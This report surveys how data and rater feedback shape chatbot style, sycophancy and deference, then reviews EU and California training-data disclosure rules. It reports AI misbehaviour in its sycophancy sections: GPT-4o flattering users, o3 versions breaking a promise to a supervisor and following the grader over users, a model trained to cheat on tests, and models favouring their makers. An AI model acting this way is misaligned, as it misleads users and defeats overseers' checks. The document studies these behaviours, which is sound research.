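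Chatbots don't write much like Stack Overflow either. In an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, cited in Liu's *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), people compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's were longer and often wrong, but people still preferred them about a third of the time, usually for their style. Liu also found that words typical of chatbots are spreading on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, so a company that licenses recent posts may be buying text shaped by earlier models.

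There is even less evidence for X. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether posts from X changed Grok's tone, and xAI's instructions to its tutors and to the chatbot could also explain its bluntness.

### Did "delve" come from raters' English?

By 2024, "delve" had become one of the best-known signs of text from ChatGPT. The journalist Alex Hern suggested a cause, which Willison summarises in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies often hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. If those raters preferred answers that sounded like good English to them, training would have taught the models to use their vocabulary with everyone. The theory claims both that human feedback taught models these words and, more specifically, that the feedback came from raters in these countries.

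Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. GPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million words in the abstracts it wrote, far more often than it appeared in the news, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts that the researchers searched. The model was therefore probably not just matching the word's frequency in its training data.

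They also searched samples of English from around the world and found no country where the overused words stood out. But most samples had only about a million words, so the search could easily have missed differences in words this rare. A test with 201 raters in India was inconclusive. Participants disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

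A larger study better supports the general claim. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 125 times in the post-trained version's. The researchers then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that post-training had made common, and people chose it 52.4 per cent of the time.

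With 4,039 ratings, that preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it seems too small to explain the change in vocabulary. In the formula for preference training, with the same penalty weight of 0.5, it would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only 1.2, while "underscore" became 29 times as common. The comparison is rough because the formula deals with whole answers, not single words. Another difficulty is that "nuanced" showed the largest increase of any word, yet in pairs where it appeared, people chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 46.6 per cent of the time.

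Some of the change may come from the example answers used in fine-tuning. The comparison of the two Llama versions cannot separate their effect from that of human feedback. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts and examined four open training pipelines. In the three with published intermediate versions, models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Olmo 3.1 gave the most popular answer 23 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 54 per cent after, although part of that increase came from the model learning to answer at all.

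The same study shows how hard it can be to trace a word to a supplier. When told to pick a word, the pretrained Olmo 3.1 never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The word became a favourite during fine-tuning, and later stages reduced its share to 7 and then 2 per cent. Because the word is rare in the post-training data, an auditor who searched the example answers for it would find little to explain the habit.

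The claim about African raters has weaker support. Juzek and Ward's study of 400 participants cannot settle it, because they recruited no comparison group from the United States or Britain. They suggest that age, dialect or hurried reading could explain the preference, and that raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the claim more directly by comparing Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which were released before and after Scale AI closed its rating platform in Nigeria. Chooi measured how closely each model's pairs of neighbouring words matched samples of Nigerian and American English. The pretrained versions were similar, but post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also used fewer contractions, which formal Nigerian English tends to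 avoid.

This is the best evidence so far that a particular workforce can affect a model's style, but it does not establish the cause. Chooi infers that Scale's Nigerian workers helped to train Llama 2, and Meta may have changed other parts of post-training between the two models. The samples of English may also contain different kinds of text. The typically American word pairs included "do you" and "I was", which suggest conversation, so Llama 2 may have moved towards formal writing in general. Chooi replies that such a shift should have affected both models, but Meta may have wanted Llama 3.1 to sound more relaxed.

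Chooi's counts of "delve" do not support the theory. The post-trained Llama 2 used the word 7 times, and Llama 3.1, which was presumably trained without Nigerian raters, used it 12 times in a text of similar length. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

The workforce is also more varied than the theory implies. In *The write stuff*, George (2024) describes writing training text for a large technology company alongside novelists, academics and freelance journalists.

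### Length, lists and dashes

Raters' preference for lists is much easier to document than their preference for particular words. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. In the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. Both figures control for length, because raters in many datasets also prefer longer answers.

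The preference for structure appears in quite different groups of people, so it looks like a general effect of human feedback and not of one vendor's workforce. But an estimated 18 per cent of the raters in Zhang and colleagues' data preferred paragraphs, and a vendor with many such raters could supply data that favours prose.

The subject of the conversations also matters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found structured formatting in more than 60 per cent of the data from chatbot voting sites, but in less than 30 per cent of PRISM, where people mostly discussed values. These studies measure what raters chose, not what models learned from those choices. Juzek and Ward cite other research finding that even slight preferences for bold text or emoji can substantially change a model's behaviour.

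The origin of chatbots' dashes is less clear. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by twelve models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg suggests that models learned the habit from Markdown, a way of formatting text that uses dashes to mark lists and divisions and is common on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit. Post-training may then have strengthened the habit in some models and removed it in others.

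If this is right, forums and coding sites helped to make dashes one of the most recognisable features of AI prose. But the main evidence from pretraining is that one Llama model used 0.49 dashes per thousand words before post-training eliminated them. That is far below the human average, so it does little to show that pretraining leads models to overuse dashes. The large differences between companies suggest that post-training is the more likely cause.

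Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* suggests that models picked up the habit from old books. GPT-4o used about ten times as many dashes as GPT-3.5, and companies scanned large numbers of printed books around the time the habit appeared. Dashes in English peaked around 1860, at about 0.35 per cent of the word count. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation, and it doesn't fit the numbers well, since a model that matched the 1860 rate would still use only a third as many dashes as GPT-4.1.

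Goedecke also tested whether raters' dialect could explain chatbots' use of dashes. Dashes made up 0.022 per cent of the word count in a collection of Nigerian English, less than a tenth of the usual rate in English. If Nigerian raters had passed on their punctuation habits, chatbots should use fewer dashes.

*The Em Dash*, by 99% Invisible, reports a simpler explanation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that his team added more dashes because users liked them and that there were now too many. If so, the habit was partly the company's own choice, regardless of what text it had bought.

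Frequent use of a Chinese construction meaning "not X but Y" may also be specific to commercial models. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve versions of smaller open models used it less than 0.5 times, and the twelve included versions with fine-tuning and preference training. Ordinary post-training therefore does not automatically produce the habit. The cause could be the commercial models' undisclosed data, their size or their makers' methods.

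Companies can train stylistic habits out of a model. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used dashes 88 per cent less often than people did before ChatGPT. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Anthropic cut Claude's use of them by 99 per cent with Opus 5.5. A model that lacks a supplier's stylistic habits may therefore still have trained on that supplier's text.

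## Does preference data make models more deferential?

People who rate answers slightly prefer ones that agree with the user, and training can turn that preference into sycophancy. The size of the effect depends heavily on who judges the answers and what the developer asks them to reward. There is also good evidence that one OpenAI model followed its grader more closely as training went on, and that several companies' models treat their makers leniently, though the cause of this leniency is unknown.

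A model can defer to the user, to the person or system that scores its answers, or to its developer and the developer's business partners. A chatbot that praises a user's bad poem may still be frank about its developer's lawsuits, so each kind of deference needs its own evidence.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct her. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, and the original model gave it 20 per cent of the time. With the penalty weight of 0.5 from the example of the two vendors, training would raise the model's rate to 27 per cent. With a lighter penalty of 0.1, the same slight preference among raters would raise it to 65 per cent.

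*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on preference data makes a model more sycophantic. Under light training, sycophancy increases if agreeing with false beliefs scores higher on average than correcting them. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if corrections score higher on average. The original model must also produce both kinds of answer, because if it almost always corrects the user, training has little agreement to amplify.

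The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs of answers, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time, and in the tenth they choose the one that corrects the user 90 per cent of the time. The one strong preference slightly outweighs the nine weak ones, so light training would make the model correct the user a little more often. In principle, a buyer could therefore offset a mild preference for agreement with a smaller number of strongly preferred corrections.

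Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per question, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, sycophancy rose on the questions where that model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

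### What have raters rewarded?

Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that are now long out of date. All five were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer, with the other features held constant. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of raters' preference, though not always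 the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Optimising for preference data had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to repeat their mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining text and example answers probably contributed too.

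In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement before judging the answer, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They applied this method to three sets of human ratings. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more, or less, than the rejected one. The last column gives the difference for mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

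| Ratings | Who judged | Agreed more | Agreed less | Difference | Mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties do not explain the small difference in Community Alignment, the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected, although most of the remaining pairs were ties. When one answer agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

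The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was reasonable. But a reward model trained mainly on valid claims might still learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the three datasets. The datasets also differ in their questions, candidate answers and raters, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the gap.

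### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot involved feedback that OpenAI got from its users for free. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives several probable causes of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy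 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not say what its main reward signal consisted of. If that signal included judgements from paid raters, purchased data may have reduced the model's flattery while users' own ratings increased it.

Some sycophancy comes from information about the user in the prompt rather than from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and tested 14 models. Unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company that adds a memory feature can therefore make its chatbot more deferential without buying any new data.

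### Would a different vendor help?

If people in general reward agreement, replacing one vendor's raters with another's would not remove this bias. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. A rater has to reduce everything she values to a choice between two answers, and the data doesn't record her reasons. Agreement with the user is easy to detect, however, so the reward model learns to score it as quality.

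The Meta results are evidence against such an absolute claim. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. The 14 models' rates of unwarranted agreement also ranged from 0.18 to nearly 48 per cent before the researchers added any profile. Developers probably trained all of these models on human preferences, so some have found ways to keep sycophancy low, whether through better ratings or other means.

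There is direct evidence that graders' instructions matter, at least when the graders are automated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric nevertheless rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rubrics that emphasised a value and some with rubrics that favoured its opposite.

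After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasised a value produced more unwarranted agreement than the opposite rubrics did, and this held for every value. The averages were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, and the gap was still growing. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. These effects are modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce them. When they chose 20 values at random, the results went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a vendor could unintentionally reward deference with a rubric meant to reward kindness.

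Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers. Human raters might respond the same way to a rule that accuracy comes first, though this experiment did not test them.

The evidence on expertise is less direct. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception alongside answers that corrected it, and did not let them look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Specialists, or raters who could check the facts, would probably do better, but the experiment included neither. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that expertise matters. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers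 thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

A rater's role and working conditions may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who write the questions and then judge the answers will reward agreement more, because they are judging support for their own beliefs. Chatbot Arena's voters do both, and their preference for answers that agree with mistaken moral claims is consistent with this conjecture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that if working conditions distort raters' judgements, they may distort everyone's in the same direction. A vendor that checks its raters against one another would then miss the problem.

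Clearer rules and time to check facts therefore look more promising than changing vendors, and the customer can ask any vendor for both.

### Deference to the grader

Training rewards high scores, so a model may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly instead of what its users or developers want. The two are impossible to tell apart when the grader gives high scores to what users and developers both want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them.

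The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. In the other set, the grader rewards single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents described what the grader rewards and what users prefer but never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

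Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run did not include safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set the others against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authority in general.

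Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
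|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. It was more honest than the other version when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, and far less honest when they described it as not rewarding honesty.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently. The grader in the documents was an automated one for code, and deference to human raters could develop differently. But the researchers saw the same pattern in another model, gpt-oss-120b. After Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained a copy in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests, the copy's average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding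 choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This makes a mistake in a grading rule more serious. If a vendor writes a verifier that checks only whether a program passes its tests, the model may learn to cheat on those tests. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it may also learn a broader habit of working out what the grader will reward, which it could apply to tasks the vendor never considered. A careful rule that rewards honesty does not fully solve this, because the model might be honest only where it expects a grader to check.

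Training on text that merely described a grader's preferences changed what the models did, so published articles and forum posts about how companies grade their models could in principle have a similar effect. This is conjecture, and any such effect would probably be much weaker, because each copy in the experiment trained on about 20 million tokens that covered little else.

### Do models go easy on their makers?

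Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company, and had other models score how favourable each answer was.

The researchers measured how favourable a company's models were to their maker, after adjusting for two differences that would make a simple average misleading. One company's scandals may be milder than another's, and some models are more favourable to every company. A score of 0 means no favouritism, while a score of 1 would mean that the models were entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others.

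Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and the four positive results are very unlikely to be due to chance. At each of these four companies, the newest model was the least biased, perhaps because developers have improved their models or because newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

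*Value Leakage* (2026) partly supports this. One question in its tests was how likely an AI bubble was to burst, and different versions mentioned different companies. Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. The evidence about Anthropic is therefore more consistent than the evidence about OpenAI.

None of this shows that raters taught the models to protect their makers. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train this tendency deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' internal writing, or that models might develop it by themselves. They cite Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which say it should avoid harming the company's reputation, as some evidence of intent. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the same document says that Claude should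 not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users.

An experiment with older models suggests that part of the answer is the name a company gives its model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match company names with good and bad words. It favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 per cent of its choices when the instructions said it was ChatGPT, but in 10 per cent when they said it was a rival's model. Models even favoured an invented company if the instructions named it as their maker.

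A false name easily reversed GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI, which would be unlikely if raters had taught it to favour OpenAI specifically. Training may instead have given the model a general habit of speaking well of whatever it is told it belongs to. Preference data could have contributed to that habit, but so could the pretraining text, in which people tend to speak well of themselves.

### What about investors and licensing partners?

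The closest thing to a test of investors' influence is *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 20 kinds of programming task that services from several companies could perform. It compared models whose makers had ties to one of those companies with models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties. Six of the ten affiliated models chose the affiliated company's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 19 percentage points. The largest gap grew to 39 points when models built whole projects as agents.

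Catal and colleagues grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, its investor and cloud partner. GPT-5.4 Mini chose the two companies' services 8 points more often than the unaffiliated models did, and 18 points more often when acting as an agent. But both GPT models still showed some preference when the researchers counted only OpenAI's services, so the results don't show whether the models also favour Microsoft.

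Popularity could also produce this kind of result. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models from several makers relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's services, and that Meta's Llama used Google's far more than Amazon's. Comparison with unaffiliated models controls for popularity to some extent, but differences in training data could still make two models behave differently. Choosing a company's software also differs from excusing its scandals.

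None of these audits tested licensing partners. Finke and Casper's method would suit the task, with negative news about publishers in place of negative news about AI companies. For OpenAI and News Corp, a researcher would also need stories about a similar publisher that has no deal with OpenAI, and models from companies that have no deal with either publisher. This rules out Meta, which also pays News Corp. If a higher score means a kinder answer, then

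partner effect = (OpenAI's score for News Corp − OpenAI's score for the other publisher) − (other models' score for News Corp − other models' score for the other publisher).

Suppose OpenAI's models average 3.5 out of 5 on stories about News Corp and 3.0 on stories about the other publisher, while the comparison models average 3.3 and 3.0. The partner effect is then 0.2. The New York Times would provide a sharper contrast, because it licenses its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI. But a difference between Amazon's and OpenAI's models could come from favourable treatment of a partner or unfavourable treatment of an opponent.

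Even a clear partner effect would not prove deference. A newspaper probably writes about its owner more favourably than its rivals do, and a model trained on its archive might repeat those descriptions. Partners that sold only retrieval rights, as AFP did to Mistral, would help distinguish these explanations. If Mistral's models described AFP unusually favourably with search switched off, articles supplied under the contract could not be the cause, and post-training would be a more likely one.

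## What must companies disclose about where their data came from?

The European Union and California both require AI companies to describe their training data publicly. But the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published under EU law don't show which newspapers, forums or data vendors supplied that data. EU law requires developers to list the main websites they scraped, and none of the three has published such a list. The law lets developers omit the names of licensing partners and data vendors. California's law appears to require those names, but it doesn't define how much detail is enough, and xAI is challenging it in court.

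### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using an official form. General-purpose models include those behind the major chatbots. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the rules for filling it in, which apply to open models as well as commercial ones and to every stage from pretraining to post-training.

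How much a developer has to reveal depends on how it got the data.

| Kind of data | What the developer must report | Must it name the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for large ones, general description of the rest | Large ones only |
| Websites the developer scraped | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, list of top sites | Top 10% of sites |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | No |
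| Other private data from third parties | General description | Only if the dataset is publicly known |
| Human judgements made to order | Description in the developer's own words | No |
| Pages fetched to answer a question | Nothing, unless the model learns from them | No |

Companies have to disclose the least about licensed data because, in the Commission's view, the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That makes sense for copyright enforcement, where the rightsholders are the ones who need the information. The Commission's other aims include helping researchers study a model's limitations and helping companies that build on the model judge how diverse its data is. The reasoning is less convincing for these aims because neither group has seen the contracts.

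A licensing deal can make a publisher less visible in a developer's disclosures. A developer whose crawler copies a newspaper's free articles may have to list the newspaper's website, but it need not name the newspaper anywhere if the newspaper blocks the crawler and delivers the same articles under a licence.

Developers should list the top 10 per cent of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. A developer that crawled a million sites would list 100,000, probably including most of the large newspapers it copied. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that developers could measure the amount of content in different ways. A photo agency might rank near the top by file size but near the bottom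 by word count. The list also leaves out sites whose text reached the developer through a public dataset such as Common Crawl.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of the public data of its type that the developer used. Common Crawl will normally exceed that threshold, but Wikipedia often won't, although it may influence a model out of proportion to its size.

Purchased preference data belongs under "other sources". The form's examples for this category include datasets that developers commissioned people to label and human data for reinforcement learning. The developer does not have to name the vendor or say how many raters worked on the data, where they lived or what rules they followed.

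The form leaves out retrieval because the Act refers only to training. In a footnote, the European Commission accepts that fetched text may significantly influence answers, and lets developers report its use voluntarily. Mistral's contract with AFP therefore doesn't have to appear in any summary, and neither do the many newer deals that cover only retrieval and display.

Developers don't have to report how much of the data came from each source either. They only choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A company that already trains on 15 trillion tokens could triple the amount of licensed news without changing any answers on the form.

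### Deadlines and enforcement

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the EU market. They have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and can leave gaps in them if they explain why the information is unavailable. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

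The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the package gave companies with existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as machine-made. The package did not postpone the training summaries, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them among the documents developers should already have complete and up to date.

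Several large developers put off publishing the required summaries until enforcement was close. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the form requires. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026, but gives November 2025 as the date Gemini 3 Pro went on the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before fines became possible. The timing suggests that companies responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself.

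The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve topics. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets (Alston & Bird, *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*) and whether the datasets were purchased or licensed (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013*, 2025). The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems for security,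 aircraft operation and national defence (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*).

Read literally, the California law requires more than the EU's form. A developer that trained on a licensed newspaper archive could hardly state its source or owner without naming the publisher, and the same goes for ratings bought from a data vendor. But Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer might therefore write "news archives licensed from publishers" and argue that this is enough.

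xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, relying on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) rightly stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

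xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law only makes companies state facts that help consumers choose between products. It called this "classic commercial speech", which American courts let governments regulate more freely than political speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an American advocacy group, expected the appeal court to rule later in 2026. If xAI wins, the United States could lose a law that might make companies name their data suppliers.

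### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published

The table compares three summaries that the companies published under the EU rules between July and September 2026.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed data | Partnerships "may include" archives | Yes, text and images | No description |
| Other private data | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | "Diverse domains and content types" | Education, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
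| Scraped websites | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only |
| Dates of scraping | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Human judgements | Data from vendors and professionals | Preference data | Preference data |
| Partners named | None | None | None |
| Data vendors named | None | None | None |
| Share from each source | None | None | None |

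Some of the wording is so general that it could describe almost any model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 (update for Grok 4.6)* describes its private data with the same phrase as OpenAI, "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also mentions licensed visual content and material from creators, but doesn't name a supplier either.

When asked whether it had licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships. This avoids conceding that its contracts are licences for training data, which may matter to OpenAI because publishers are suing it. OpenAI has not said why it answered this way.

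None of the three companies listed the websites it scraped, even though the form calls for a list. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, examined the 39 summaries it had found from all developers, and none named specific sites (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Developers have some room to argue, because the Commission's notes also refer to a summary in "narrative form". But the form calls for domain names and gives "example.com" as a model, so descriptions such as "math sites" and "region-specific portals" probably fall short.

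OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention news in their descriptions, although it is the form's first example of a kind of website. They mention technical, academic, government and reference material instead. The models may still have been trained on a lot of news, because OpenAI and Anthropic both used Common Crawl, which contains a great deal of it. Neither company gave the dates of the copies it used, so nobody can look up which articles were in them.

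Even the dates can be hard to interpret. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the start of its scraping, more than two years before the company was founded. The date may be that of the oldest pages, or OpenAI may have included material that someone else collected.

The summaries do contain some new information. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had licensed text and images from rightsholders, four months before the press reported its first deal with a news publisher. It must therefore have had at least one earlier licence, perhaps with an image library or a publisher of books or research. This confirms that public lists of deals are incomplete, but it doesn't identify the missing deals.

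Anthropic also states that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models, and Google lists datasets that come directly from its employees. Finke and Casper suggested that training on employees' internal writing might make a model more lenient towards its maker. The summaries show that both companies' models could have been trained on such data, but Finke and Casper found no significant favouritism in Google's, so the presence of such data alone does little to explain favouritism.

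Outsiders cannot easily check these disclosures. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the summaries have no central register and nobody audits the answers. He adds that a company which trained mostly on licensed data would tick the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

The AI Accountability Lab now grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. The lab has found 80 summaries and thinks another 46 models should have one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5's C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's C+ and C.

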